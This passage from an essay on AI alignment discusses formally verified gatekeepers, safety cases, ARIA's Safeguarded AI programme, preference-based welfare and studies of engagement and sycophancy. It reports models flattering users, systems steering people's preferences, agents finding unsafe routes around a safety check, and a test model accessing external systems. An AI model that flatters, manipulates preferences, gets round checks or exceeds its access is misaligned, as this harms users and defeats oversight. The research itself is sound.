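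A proof can also give a probability. Suppose the chance that the valve sticks and releases too much is at most 1 in 100,000 per dose, and no patient receives more than 100 doses. The chance that the valve causes an overdose during a patient's stay is then at most 100/100,000, or 0.1%.

### When the world model is wrong

The philosopher James Fetzer argued in 1988 that nobody can prove that a program will work on a physical computer. A proof concerns mathematical objects, and only observation can show whether a machine behaves like them. For example, a nurse might load the pump with double-strength morphine. Every step of the certificate would still be true, but the patient could receive 14 milligrams in an hour.

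Dalrymple and colleagues accept much of this. They note that attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting the hardware's physical properties, and that even perfect knowledge of physics would not be enough to tell whether a molecule is poisonous, since that depends on facts about human cells.

Proponents reply that engineers can include uncertainty in the world model, so that the guarantee weakens when the model is less reliable. They add that every method of making AI safe relies on beliefs about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit, so a regulator can challenge them. Both replies are sound, but the beliefs could still be false.

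Their other reply is less convincing. They argue that if an AI can carry out complicated plans reliably enough to endanger humanity, then accurate models of the world must be possible. But the AI's knowledge might be in a form that no human can audit. The AI would also need only one plan that works, whereas a verifier has to rule out every harmful outcome that the specification covers.

A small chance of a wrong model can outweigh everything the proof achieves. Let $r$ be the proved risk and $\delta$ the probability that the model is wrong, and assume the worst, which is that a wrong model always leads to harm. Then

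$$\Pr(\text{harm}) \le \delta + (1-\delta)\,r$$

With the pump's proved risk of 0.1% and a 2% chance that the model is wrong, the upper limit on the risk is $0.02 + 0.98 \times 0.001$, or about 2.1%. Even a proof of zero risk would lower it only to 2%. The hospital would gain more by having the pump scan a barcode on each syringe. Somebody also has to estimate the 2% from experience, because the proof cannot supply it.

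The guarantee weakens as the number of steps grows. According to Dalrymple and colleagues, if a model is wrong with probability at most $\epsilon$ at each step, a policy with a proof for $n$ steps behaves as specified with probability at least $(1-\epsilon)^n$. If $\epsilon$ is 1 in 10,000, this lower bound is about 90% over 1,000 steps and 37% over 10,000.

They therefore suggest deploying a system for a limited time and verifying it again before it continues. They also want a monitor that looks for signs that the model is wrong, and a backup that can take over. A sensor in the pump could detect morphine leaving the syringe faster than the model predicts, stop the pump and call a nurse.

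### When the specification is wrong

A proof can also fail people when its model is accurate but the specification does not express what they meant. Many specifications need a definition of harm. As a starting point, Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that an event causes harm if it leads to an outcome worse than a default, and if an alternative event would have led to a better outcome. They admit that using this definition in a complex world model would be a challenge.

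Whether a refusal counts as harm depends on the default. Suppose a patient's condition scores 0.3 in untreated pain and 0.7 with good pain relief, and the pump wrongly refuses the dose that would have relieved the pain. The refusal causes harm if the default is good care, but not if the default is untreated pain, because 0.3 is then no worse than the default. A verifier could check either version, but somebody has to decide what the patient is entitled to expect.

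Language models could translate people's wishes into formal rules, but so far they often change the meaning. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, surveys 38 studies of language-model agents and reports that on one benchmark, only 24.8% to 34.2% of translations into a formal planning language kept the original meaning. Newer models may quickly improve on that figure, but a mistranslation is dangerous because the verifier will then produce a valid proof of the wrong statement.

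Ammann points out that as machines do more of the proving, people's trust comes to depend on the specifications and the assumptions around them. She wants tools that show people edge cases and hidden assumptions before they approve a specification. For the pump, such a tool might prompt the hospital to confirm whether it meant 7 milligrams for a child as well.

### A proof of no harm is not a proof of benefit

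A useless pump that never gave a dose would satisfy the limit of 7 milligrams. The hospital could add a requirement that the pump gives a dose within five seconds of any squeeze outside the lockout. A verifier could check this too, and the useless pump would fail. But the patient might still be in pain, because 1 milligram every ten minutes is too little for some people. A proof that the pump helps would need a world model that describes how morphine affects this patient's pain, and a specification that states how to weigh pain relief against drowsiness.

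Blocking unsafe actions can also leave a system doing little useful work. Dantas and colleagues report one study of agents that use tools to carry out customers' transactions. A safety check blocked 94% of the agents' unsafe actions, but in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly, because they found other unsafe routes. Nobody has yet repeated the study, and Dantas and colleagues give seven of the field's nine main claims the lowest rating for certainty.

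Assistance games are one way to include benefit in a specification. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that a verifier could check whether an AI is provably beneficial to the human within such a game. This would combine the two senses of "provably beneficial", because a real system would have a guarantee stated in terms of the human's own reward. The guarantee would also depend on the assumptions of both approaches, including an accurate model of how people's behaviour relates to their preferences.

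### An impossibility result and its limits

Some researchers argue that a general guarantee of safety is mathematically impossible. In the unreviewed preprint *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, Pérez-Acle (2026) imagines an AI assistant that writes programs and a gatekeeper that decides from the code whether each one may run. A program is safe if it never performs a certain forbidden action, which the paper calls opening the safe. The gatekeeper relies on certificates that a machine can check in finite time.

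The proof that some safe programs must lack a certificate has four steps:

1. Take any program $M$. If $M$ eventually stops, anyone can confirm this by running it and waiting. But no method can confirm, for every program that runs forever, that it does so. If one existed, someone could use both methods at once and always learn whether a program stops, which Alan Turing proved impossible.
2. Build a new program that runs $M$ internally, with no visible effect, and opens the safe if $M$ stops.
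3. This new program is safe exactly when $M$ runs forever.
4. Suppose every safe program had a certificate and no unsafe program did. To confirm that $M$ runs forever, someone could build the new program and search for its certificate. The search would succeed exactly when $M$ runs forever, which contradicts the first step.

Unsafe programs are different, because a gatekeeper can expose any of them by running it until it opens the safe.

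Pérez-Acle gives an example of a program that nobody can currently certify. It checks the even numbers from 4 upwards and opens the safe if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. Goldbach's conjecture is that no such number exists. Certifying the program would mean proving this conjecture, which mathematicians have not done.

The result assumes that programs can express any computation, with no limit on time or memory, and that the rule concerns their visible behaviour over the whole run. It also assumes that the gatekeeper must approve every safe program and no unsafe ones. Pérez-Acle credits the central construction to earlier work by Alfonseca and colleagues, so this part does not depend on the preprint's new claims.

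A gatekeeper that may reject some safe programs escapes the result. Let $P$ be the set of all safe programs, $O$ the ones it has an obligation to approve, and $A$ the ones it does approve. It needs only

$$O \subseteq A \subseteq P$$

Suppose $O$ contains only programs with two instructions, which load a number and return it. These programs are all safe, and the gatekeeper can recognise them by reading them, so it can approve exactly those and reject everything else. The pump's program also belongs to a class that is easy to certify, as its proof shows. Linux's eBPF verifier similarly lets an extension into the core of the operating system only if it can prove the extension safe, and programmers put up with the rejection of some safe extensions.

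A time limit also makes the problem solvable, since the gatekeeper can run each program in isolation until the time is up. But no checker that is always right can be much quicker than this on every program. An adversary could write a program that runs the checker on itself and then does the opposite of what the checker predicts, so any verdict reached early enough for the program to act on it would be wrong.

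Ordinary programs rarely cause such trouble. Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million random programs and excluded those whose status could not be settled. Only 1.6% were unsafe, and running the programs for 128 steps exposed every unsafe one. This offers limited reassurance about AI safety, where the worry is that a capable system might write programs to fool the gatekeeper. The system could not fool a gatekeeper that demands a valid certificate, but it could submit many safe programs that such a gatekeeper would have to reject.

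*Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (Hasan, 2026), another unreviewed preprint, claims more than it proves. It measures a record's complexity by the length of the shortest program that can produce it, and shows that, above some level, a fixed proof system cannot prove that a record both complies with a policy and exceeds that level of complexity. Hasan concludes that no fixed verifier can certify all complex records that comply. This does not follow, because a verifier does not need to prove that a record is complex. If the policy is that a car must stay below 30 miles an hour, a checker can certify a compliant log of any complexity by reading the speeds in it.

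### The Safeguarded AI programme

The most ambitious public attempt to put guaranteed safe AI into practice has changed direction. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government body, started Safeguarded AI in 2024 with Dalrymple as director and a budget of £59m. The programme originally aimed to show that advanced AI could be economically useful in safety-critical work under mathematical guarantees. ARIA hoped this would build agreement that powerful AI should interact with the world only through a "gatekeeper" that verifies the AI's actions.

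The University of Oxford reported in April 2025 that nine teams would work on guarantees for safety-critical sectors (*Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI*). One of the programme's teams interviewed more than 80 people in the pharmaceutical supply chain and built mathematical models of their work.

In November 2025 ARIA cancelled its plan to fund a team to develop specialised machine learning for the programme. Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that each new frontier model had been more capable than he expected. He now thought general models would soon gain most of the necessary abilities anyway. ARIA moved the £18m it had set aside for this work into tools for modelling and proof.

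ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme later dropped a planned second round of projects on physical systems and turned to cybersecurity. Its original case assumed that developers might not make high-risk AI openly available, but rapid progress disproved this, according to ARIA's page *Safeguarded AI*.

Ammann, who succeeded Dalrymple as director, set out the new plan in May 2026. She thinks international agreement on a gatekeeper has become less likely, so the programme now tries to make society more resilient. It is building open-source tools that let large numbers of AI agents write software and prove it correct. Cybersecurity comes first because AI makes attacks easier, and because seL4 had already shown that verified software can resist attack. Such proofs took people a great deal of labour, which ARIA hopes AI will greatly reduce.

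The change also shifts much of the planned work from guaranteeing what an AI system does when it runs something like a power grid to guaranteeing the software that AI writes. Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall for power, water and air traffic systems that communicate over the internet. Such a firewall could protect people from an attack by a harmful AI, but it would not make any AI beneficial.

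ARIA has since announced £22m for eight cybersecurity projects, ranging from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices. The programme is still recruiting. Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* lists awards of £2.5m to £3.5m per team and a next deadline of 31 October 2026. The programme is due to end in late 2027.

Part of the programme concerns who writes the specifications. Ammann notes that a specification contains choices about how much risk to accept and how to trade one group's preferences against another's. For the pump, patients in severe pain might accept a higher risk of overdose than the hospital would. The programme's goals include processes in which the people affected can deliberate about such limits, and mathematical bargaining methods for combining their preferences when information about them is incomplete. Ammann presents these as open problems.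 The aim is for specifications to come close to what the public would endorse on reflection, so guaranteed safe AI also relies on what Gabriel calls informed preferences.

### Safety cases

A developer who cannot prove that a system is safe can still be required to argue that it is. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries have long used safety cases.

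OpenAI proposed safety cases for AI in September 2026. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026) had reported in August that one of OpenAI's unreleased models had accessed external systems during internal cyber tests. OpenAI tightened its controls and paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error.

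A safety case for the pump might claim that it is acceptably safe for adults recovering from surgery on one ward. That claim would depend on several smaller ones. The certificate would show that the program limits the dose, bench tests would show how often the valve sticks, and observation would show how often nurses load the wrong syringe. A reviewer could accept the certificate and still reject the case because the hospital had watched too few nurses.

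The safety case can therefore cover the assumptions that a proof takes for granted, but its conclusion depends on judgement. Test evidence can also look stronger than it is. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that completes a million miles without a test driver intervening, and infer that it probably fails less than once per million miles. But a car that averages one failure per million miles has a 37% chance of completing a million miles without a failure. Ruling out that failure rate with 95% confidence would take about three million failure-free miles, and the result would apply only to similar roads and traffic.

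Dalrymple and colleagues call for safety cases with quantitative guarantees, based on theory, experiments or both. A developer could combine the two by offering a proof for each red line that engineers can define precisely and arguing from evidence for the rest. For a chatbot that gives medical advice, the argument from evidence would have to cover nearly everything that makes the advice good or bad.

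## Are a person's preferences the right measure of their good?

A developer who argues that a chatbot's medical advice is good for patients needs some measure of what is good for a patient. Russell would use the patient's own preferences, as most alignment methods do in practice. Philosophers have long disagreed about whether preferences can measure a person's good, and several groups of AI researchers now think they cannot.

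### The case for preferences

Relying on preferences respects people's own judgement. If Ana, the retired woman of the earlier examples, would rather spend her savings on a trip to Lisbon than on a new kitchen, it seems presumptuous for a machine to decide that the kitchen is better for her. The economist John Harsanyi called this principle preference autonomy. Loeb (1995) rejects theories that define a person's good by informed preferences, but thinks they survive clever counterexamples because they fit two powerful intuitions. Roughly, these are that what is good for Ana should be able to motivate her, and that she can be wrong about it when she lacks information.

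A machine can also learn about people's preferences by watching what they choose. A company or government that relies on preferences does not need an official theory of the good life, which many of its users or citizens would reject.

### Adapted, mistaken and distant preferences

People who cannot have something often stop wanting it. The social theorist Jon Elster compared them to the fox in the fable who decides that the grapes he cannot reach are sour. Sen and Nussbaum made a similar point about deprivation. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) summarises the point as preferences adapting to what is available to people.

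Suppose a woman's family never let her go to school, and she now says she does not want to read. A system that measures benefit by her preferences will record no loss and have no reason to offer her lessons. Her preferences will also be easy to satisfy, so the system will rate the most deprived people as needing the least help.

Adapting one's preferences to what is available is not always a fault. A runner who loses a leg and comes to love chess has done this, and few people would call the new preference suspect. Elster distinguished wants that shrink without a person noticing from wants that a person deliberately reshapes. Critics therefore need some way to tell bad adaptation from good. The obvious way is to point to something valuable that the person is missing, but that already assumes a view about what is good for them.

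A simpler problem is that preferences can rest on false beliefs. Ana may want a herbal pill because she thinks it will improve her memory, when the pill will make it worse. A defender of preferences can reply that she wants the pill only as a means, and that her preference for a better memory is the one that counts.

Some preferences are not about the person's own life, such as the wish for a stranger's recovery in Parfit's example. Counting only preferences about one's own life excludes that wish, but it also excludes much that people want help with. If Ana asks her assistant to arrange a gift to a hospital abroad, it should probably do so, even if the gift does nothing for her. What an assistant should do for Ana is a different question from what is good for her, and her preferences may be a better answer to the first question than to the second.

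### What a fully informed person would want

The usual response is to idealise the preferences. The philosopher Peter Railton holds that what is good for Ana is what a fully informed and clear-thinking Ana would want her actual self to want. He refers to her actual self because the two may need different things. A fully informed Ana would have no use for an encyclopaedia, but she might well want the ordinary Ana to own one. This version easily handles the case of the herbal pill. It may also handle the case of the woman who never went to school, if knowing what reading is like would make her want to read.

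Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, calls the approach unworkable. The informed adviser has to compare all the lives that Ana might lead, and Sobel argues that no single viewpoint allows this. *Against utilitarianism*, a post by the writer Gwern on the forum LessWrong, reconstructs the argument by going through the ways in which she might learn about them:

1. She could study the lives without living them. But experience may teach things about a life that no description can.
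2. She could live them one after another and remember each. But the memories would change the later lives. Someone who remembers twenty years as an atheist cannot find out what it is like to be a nun who has never doubted.
3. She could live each life with no memory of the others and recover all the memories at the end. But the verdicts she formed inside those lives may conflict, and nothing determines which of them is correct.

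Sobel, quoted in Murphy (1999), says that the limits idealisation removes "play a fundamental role in shaping our capacity to value". In *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good*, Rosati (1995) raises a related difficulty about choices such as a religious or a secular life. Each path would make the person someone with different loves and aversions, and it is unclear how to compare the two sets.

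Gwern replies that the argument requires an adviser who never makes a mistake, and that every moral theory would fail such a test. One commenter on the post points out that anyone can judge a day with a good book better than a day of being beaten up by baboons. Another suggests that if some informed versions of a person recommend one life and some recommend another, the two lives may be incomparable. On these replies, idealised preferences can still settle easy comparisons, but they offer little guidance on whether to emigrate or enter a convent, where people might most want advice.

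The philosopher David Enoch also questions why we should idealise preferences at all. People check that a watch's battery is charged because the time does not depend on the watch. If the watch's reading determined the time, a flat battery could not make the watch wrong. Likewise, if something is good for Ana because she wants it, it is not obvious why her wants need correcting. The best answer may be that Ana wants her mistakes corrected. That would justify correcting her errors about the pill, but not deferring to an ideal adviser whose opinion she would not care about.

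### Preferences as evidence

The philosopher Daniel Hausman denies that welfare consists in getting what one wants, but thinks that wants are often good evidence of what is good for people. He and Michael McPherson used this idea to defend welfare economics, which measures benefits by people's preferences. Preferences are good evidence when people are concerned with their own interests and judge them reasonably well. Ana's choice of a winter coat is therefore strong evidence about which coat is better for her, but her decision to send £500 to a caller who claims to be from her bank is very weak evidence that the transfer is good for her.

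On this view, the herbal pill and the sick stranger are cases in which one of the conditions fails. Sarch (2015), in *Hausman and McPherson on Welfare Economics and Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare*, replies that this defence is incomplete because Hausman and McPherson have not shown that preferences are reliable enough. Checking their reliability would require another measure of welfare, and choosing that measure brings back the dispute between theories of welfare. But the theories agree that severe pain and loneliness are usually bad for people, so researchers could at least check whether preferences are reliable in those areas.

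The evidential view would also change how an assistance game works. In Russell's model, the human knows the parameter $\theta$ that determines the reward. If $\theta$ describes Ana's welfare instead of her preferences, she may be wrong about it. The robot in her attic stops asking once she errs too often, so it could stop even if she knew exactly what she wanted, if she often wanted things that were bad for her. Treating preferences as the goal therefore gives people some protection against interference, which a designer who treats them as evidence has to add as a separate rule.

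### Preferentism and incommensurable values

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues use the name preferentism for a cluster of four theses that most alignment research accepts at least in part:

- People's behaviour is roughly what one would expect if they were maximising the satisfaction of their preferences, which a utility function can represent.
- Rational agents maximise expected utility, and engineers should design and analyse AI by that standard.
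- An AI is aligned with one person if it maximises the satisfaction of that person's preferences.
- An AI is aligned with many people if it maximises the satisfaction of their combined preferences.

A utility function gives every option a number, so it ranks any two options as exactly equal or one above the other. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that human values do not always allow such a ranking. Their example is someone who must choose between staying in a democracy at serious risk of poverty and moving to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. The person may find neither option better and still not consider them equal.

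A standard test distinguishes a gap in someone's preferences from a tie. Let $A$ be staying, $B$ be moving, and $A^+$ be staying with an extra £100. If $A$ and $B$ were tied, then $u(A) = u(B)$, and since $u(A^+) > u(A)$, the person would prefer $A^+$ to $B$. But somebody who is torn between freedom and security will probably still be torn after an offer of £100, and no assignment of a single number to each option can represent that.

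Defenders of utility theory reply that people with gaps can be exploited. A person with $A^+$ might swap it for $B$, since she doesn't prefer $A^+$ to $B$, and then swap $B$ for $A$, losing £100 for nothing. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, following recent work by Thornley and Petersen, answer that she can avoid this by never accepting an option worse than one she has already turned down. Under that rule she refuses the second swap. So having gaps need not be irrational, and an advanced AI could have them.

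The practical worry is that a machine with a complete ranking of the options will favour one before the person has formed a preference. If thousands of people ask the same assistant about emigrating, a small difference in how it scores the options could lead it to steer most of them towards the same choice. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want the assistant to explain the options and help each person make an informed choice, without taking a position on which is best.

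### Standards for a role

One proposal replaces preferences with standards suited to a system's job. For a narrow system, these standards are specific to its task. For a general-purpose assistant, they come from the ideal of a good assistant, one that stays aware that it may misunderstand what a person wants, respects the values behind a request, lets those values change without manipulating them, and refuses to harm other people. Under this proposal, everyone with a stake in the system should help negotiate the standards.

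Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think that developers already do something like this but describe it badly. When developers train models on human feedback, they typically ask raters whether an answer is helpful, truthful or harmless. A rater can mark an answer about tax law as accurate without personally wanting to read about tax law. The ratings are information about a standard for answers, so they do not reveal a "true reward function" in anyone's head.

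The proposal keeps preferences in a smaller role. An assistant still has to learn what each user likes, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept reward functions for limited tasks such as buying groceries, where people readily trade quality against cost. Beyond such tasks, the ideal of a good assistant gives less guidance than it seems to. For example, two conscientious assistants could disagree about whether to remind Ana of her memoirs when she asks for another television series, and the ideal doesn't determine which is right.

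### Thick values, a floor and the formation of wants

Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *Full-Stack Alignment*, want to align both institutions and AI systems with what people value. They object that a preference ordering records what people choose but not why. If a man puts his career before his family, the ordering is the same whether he is ambitious or giving in to social pressure. Economists and philosophers have tried to correct preferences by discarding choices made under addiction or adjusting for bias. Edelman and colleagues reply that each correction relies on a judgement from outside preference theory, since preferences alone cannot determine what counts as full information or which conditions make a choice unreliable.

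"Full-Stack Alignment" proposes replacing preferences with "thick models of value", which would record people's reasons and the links between their values. For example, a model might record that someone values health in order to be present for their children. An assistant with such a model might find that a user who asks about health cares about vitality and joy rather than living as long as possible. The model would limit what counts as a value, much as grammar limits what counts as a sentence, without choosing anyone's values for them. The paper argues that writing values down as ordinary text is not enough, because a slogan can mean almost anything in a new situation. It concedes that thick models are still mostly theoretical, with few working examples.

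Kazeev and Phan make a harsher criticism in *Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026). They think that even coherent preferences that a society accepts as legitimate often lead it into dysfunction, and that people with bad values may simply endorse those values when they negotiate. They propose that an AI should aim at competence, within constraints of factual accuracy, honesty and lawfulness, and should adapt to different values only if it still meets these fixed requirements. For instance, it would refuse to help arrange a bribe even where bribery is normal.

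Kazeev and Phan make honesty a constraint because a system that aims only at good outcomes would learn to deceive people for their own good, for example by exaggerating a treatment's benefits so that patients keep taking it. But they still rely on preferences in two places: they judge competence by the user's goal, and they justify the floor as what people want from AI on reflection. Their account mostly replaces immediate preferences with considered ones, rather than abandoning preferences altogether.

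In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) propose governing how AI shapes people's preferences instead of treating those preferences as a fixed target. They distinguish short-term wants, practical goals, commitments tied to a person's identity, and abstract values, all of which can change. They consider AI's influence on these acceptable if the resulting values stay coherent, rest on good information and are ones the person endorses on reflection. The influence must also avoid manipulation and leave the person able to act when the future is uncertain.

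These conditions can conflict. A religious convert may fully endorse the new faith even though it contradicts much of what they used to value. The approach also treats alignment as a control problem in which people's values are among the quantities the system affects. Recommendation systems do affect people's values, but it would be worrying to give them that task.

### When a machine can change what people want

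Standard training maximises a sum of rewards over time. If a person's tastes can change, the sum is incomplete until somebody specifies which tastes determine each reward. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, make this explicit by writing the reward as $R_\theta$, where $\theta$ includes whatever affects the person's evaluations and the AI's actions can change $\theta$.

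Suppose Ana's assistant can follow one of three plans over a spring and an autumn. It can run her errands, which leaves her tastes as they are. It can coax her into finishing her memoirs, her great ambition, although months at a desk will make her hate writing. Or it can introduce her to a television series she now considers a waste of time but will come to love. The memoirs plan resembles an example that Carroll and colleagues adapt from Parfit, in which a man longs to be a poet but would dislike being one.

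The scores below are illustrative. Each sum gives the spring first and then the autumn, and Ana's tastes change between the two.

| Plan | By her tastes in spring | By the tastes she ends up with | By her tastes in each season |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errands | 2 + 2 = 4 | 2 + 2 = 4 | 2 + 2 = 4 |
| Memoirs | 3 + 5 = 8 | −4 − 4 = −8 | 3 − 4 = −1 |
| Television | −1 − 3 = −4 | 6 + 6 = 12 | −1 + 6 = 5 |

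Ana's earlier self would choose the memoirs, while her later self favours television because that plan produces the most satisfied later self. If the assistant is forbidden to alter her tastes, only the errands remain as an option.

Judging each season by the tastes she has at the time also selects television. Television's lead would grow over a longer period, because each further season of it would add 6, while each season of errands would add only 2. Carroll and colleagues prove a general version of this result for a simple case in which a person's preferences can change once and never change back. If life after the change brings a higher average reward than any life without it, a system that plans far enough ahead will always cause the change.

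Richard Pettigrew, a philosopher who wrote about such choices after a long period of trying to decide whether to adopt a child, would let all the selves count. Pettigrew, in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, treats himself as a collective of past, present and future selves with different values, and averages those values with weights. If the earlier Ana has weight $w$ and the later Ana $1-w$, the plans are worth

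$$\text{errands} = 4, \qquad \text{memoirs} = 16w - 8, \qquad \text{television} = 12 - 16w$$

Television has the highest average if $w$ is below 0.5, errands if it is between 0.5 and 0.75, and the memoirs if it is above 0.75. The outcome therefore depends on the weights, which need a justification that the preferences do not supply. The average also assumes that the two Anas' scores are on the same scale. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues add that dividing a life into separate selves ignores the practical unity that makes someone one person.

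Carroll and colleagues suggest a more cautious rule, under which the assistant may follow a plan only if every self Ana could become rates it at least as highly as having no assistant. Suppose having no assistant is worth 0, and every possible Ana values the errands at 2 a season. Then the errands pass, the memoirs fail because the Ana who hates writing scores them at −8, and television fails because the earlier Ana scores it at −4.

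The rule often permits nothing except inaction. It would also stop a tutor from offering reading lessons to the woman who never went to school if she would find them a nuisance now, however grateful she might be later. Carroll and colleagues compare eight rules, and each one either allows influence that seems wrong in some cases or is too cautious to be useful.

The mathematics alone cannot distinguish good influence from bad. In an example from Carroll and colleagues, a system can turn a man called Bob into a conspiracy theorist. He scores the first step at −100 and every later one at +100. They note that the influence can seem desirable if the same numbers are given a different story. Bob might, for instance, be learning to enjoy difficult music. A rule against all influence avoids having to judge which influence is good, but it is hard to follow because even asking a question can shape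 the answer. Kanwal and Tran cite experiments in which people were more willing to choose a medical treatment when researchers described its results as survival rates instead of death rates, although the probabilities were identical.

### How much Russell can keep

Russell can answer some of these objections. In *Human Compatible*, preferences rank whole possible futures rather than single purchases. This answers most objections about mistaken beliefs, because Ana would rank a future in which the pill damages her memory below one in which it does not. The example of the sick stranger is also only a weak objection to his proposal. Russell wants machines to do what people want, and a machine that helped cure the stranger would be doing so, whether or not the cure improved the wisher's life.

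Incommensurable values are harder for Russell to handle. In an assistance game, the machine is unsure of a ranking the human already has. If a person has no ranking of two options, asking them cannot reveal one. The off-switch theorem also assumes that each action has a single value $U$ to the human, so it would need a new proof to cover a person whose ranking has gaps. Sobel's objection fully applies too, because ranking whole futures requires a comparison between lives that Sobel thinks cannot be made from any viewpoint.

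Russell, one of Carroll's co-authors, acknowledges the problem of change. He warned in *Human Compatible* that a system built to satisfy people's future preferences will try to make those preferences easier to satisfy. Ranking whole futures partly solves the problem. In spring, Ana can rank a future in which software has reshaped her tastes below one in which it has not, which gives the machine a reason to leave them alone. But this gives the earlier Ana authority over the later one, who may be stuck with memoirs she hates. If the machine instead follows her preferences as they change, it again has a reason to change them.

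A person's preferences are evidence about their good, and respecting those preferences helps protect them from meddling. But preferences are not a complete measure of a person's good, because someone has to decide which ones count when the person is misinformed, deprived or changing.

### What would change minds

A defender of preferences should concede if there is a person who is well informed, under no pressure and content on reflection, but whose life is still going badly in some way an assistant ought to care about. The woman who never learned to read is the critics' best candidate, but only if she stays content after finding out what reading is like. If she then wants lessons, her informed preferences give the right answer. If she still doesn't, the critics have to explain what she is missing without relying on her ever caring about it.

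The critics should concede if their own standards rest on preferences. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues say that a good assistant does not manipulate people. If manipulation is wrong only because people, on reflection, do not want to be manipulated, then role-based standards are a practical way of serving considered preferences. If manipulation wrongs people even when they would not mind it, the standards have a basis other than preferences.

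Experiments could test part of this dispute. Edelman and colleagues expect thick models to apply better to new situations than preference models do. Researchers could record people's choices in familiar situations, along with their reasons, then build one model from the choices alone and another from both. They could compare how well each model predicts what the same people endorse, after reflection, in unfamiliar situations. If the model built from choices alone did equally well, the practical case for replacing preferences would be much weaker.

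## What happens when systems are trained on what people choose or approve

Developers cannot train a system directly on what is good for people, so they usually train it on something easier to record, such as a click, a rating or a completed task. Several experiments have compared signals like these with another measure of benefit. Most studied finished systems and did not train new ones, so they can show what behaviour a signal would reward, but not how much training on it would change a system.

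### Clicks and time spent

Russell's example of a badly chosen objective was maximising clicks on a social media feed. In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) tested whether a feed with this kind of objective shows people what they say they want. CHAI funded the work. Twitter's algorithm at the time ranked tweets by predicting ten kinds of engagement, including whether a user would reply, retweet or linger on a tweet for at least two minutes.

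In February 2023, 806 Twitter users installed a browser extension that collected the first ten tweets the algorithm had chosen for them and hid them. The researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts each person followed. Participants then read both sets in a random order and said whether they wanted to see more tweets like each one.

Users valued the tweets the algorithm chose only slightly more than the recent tweets, by 0.06 standard deviations (a measure of how widely the answers vary). They valued the political tweets it chose less than the recent ones, by 0.18. But Twitter's own tests had found that people spent more time on the site with the algorithm than with tweets in date order, so a company judging the algorithm by time spent would have counted it as a clear success. The algorithm also picked tweets that expressed more anger, by 0.47 standard deviations,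 and more hostility to the reader's political opponents, by 0.24.

Milli and colleagues then built a third feed from the same tweets, ranked by what each user had said they wanted. It was less angry and less partisan than the algorithm's feed. But almost all the fall in partisanship came from leaving out tweets by the other side, and attacks on the other side were about as common as in the algorithm's feed. Twitter might do better with the same method because it could choose from far more than twenty tweets.

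The audit recorded people's feeds at single moments, so it cannot show how months of either ranking would affect people. Its participants were also younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users in a 2020 survey. More importantly here, the audit compares one kind of preference with another. It records how tweets made people feel but does not measure whether anyone's life went better.

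Time spent is a doubtful measure for chatbots too. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) followed 981 people who exchanged more than 300,000 messages with a chatbot over four weeks. The researchers, from OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab, included Pattie Maes, Shneiderman's opponent in the 1997 debate. They randomly assigned participants to text or one of two voices, and to personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations, then measured loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use.

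The first version of the paper, in March 2025, reported some differences between these conditions, but the revised version of October 2025 found no significant ones. Heavier use was associated with worse outcomes, whichever chatbot people had.

The researchers assigned the type of chatbot but let people decide how much to use it, so people who were already becoming lonelier may have turned to it more. Everyone in the trial had a chatbot, so there is no comparison with people who had none. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* reports the same trial alongside an analysis of more than 4 million conversations and a survey of over 4,000 users, but neither addition can establish whether the loneliness or the heavy use came first. The trial does not show that chatbots harm people, but those who used them most fared worse, which makes it hard to argue that a chatbot must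 be good for people because they keep coming back.

### Ratings of advice

Learning from human feedback relies on ratings, which take more thought than clicks but can be biased when the user is involved in the dispute being discussed. If Ana, the retired woman from the earlier examples, quarrels with her sister and asks a chatbot who was wrong, she may well give a higher rating to the answer that takes her side.

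Researchers call a model's excessive agreement or flattery sycophancy. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (*Science*, 2026), Cheng, Lee and colleagues first measured how common it is. They took 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and readers judge who was at fault. In every post they used, readers had blamed the writer. Eleven models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and other developers sided with the writer in 51% of these cases on average. The forum's verdicts reflect its users' norms, but the result held when they used the judgements of paid online workers instead.

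They then ran three experiments on the effects of such replies, with 2,405 participants in the United States. In two, participants imagined being the person blamed in one of four disputes from the forum and read a reply that approved or disapproved of what they had done. One also varied how warm the reply sounded, and the other whether participants believed a person or an AI had written it. In the third experiment, participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. The table gives the estimated effect of approval compared with disapproval, in points on a scale from 1 to 7.

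| | Imagined dispute, tone varied (804 people) | Imagined dispute, supposed writer varied (801) | Real conflict, live chat (800) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to apologise or make amends | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Rating of the reply's quality | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Likelihood of asking again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

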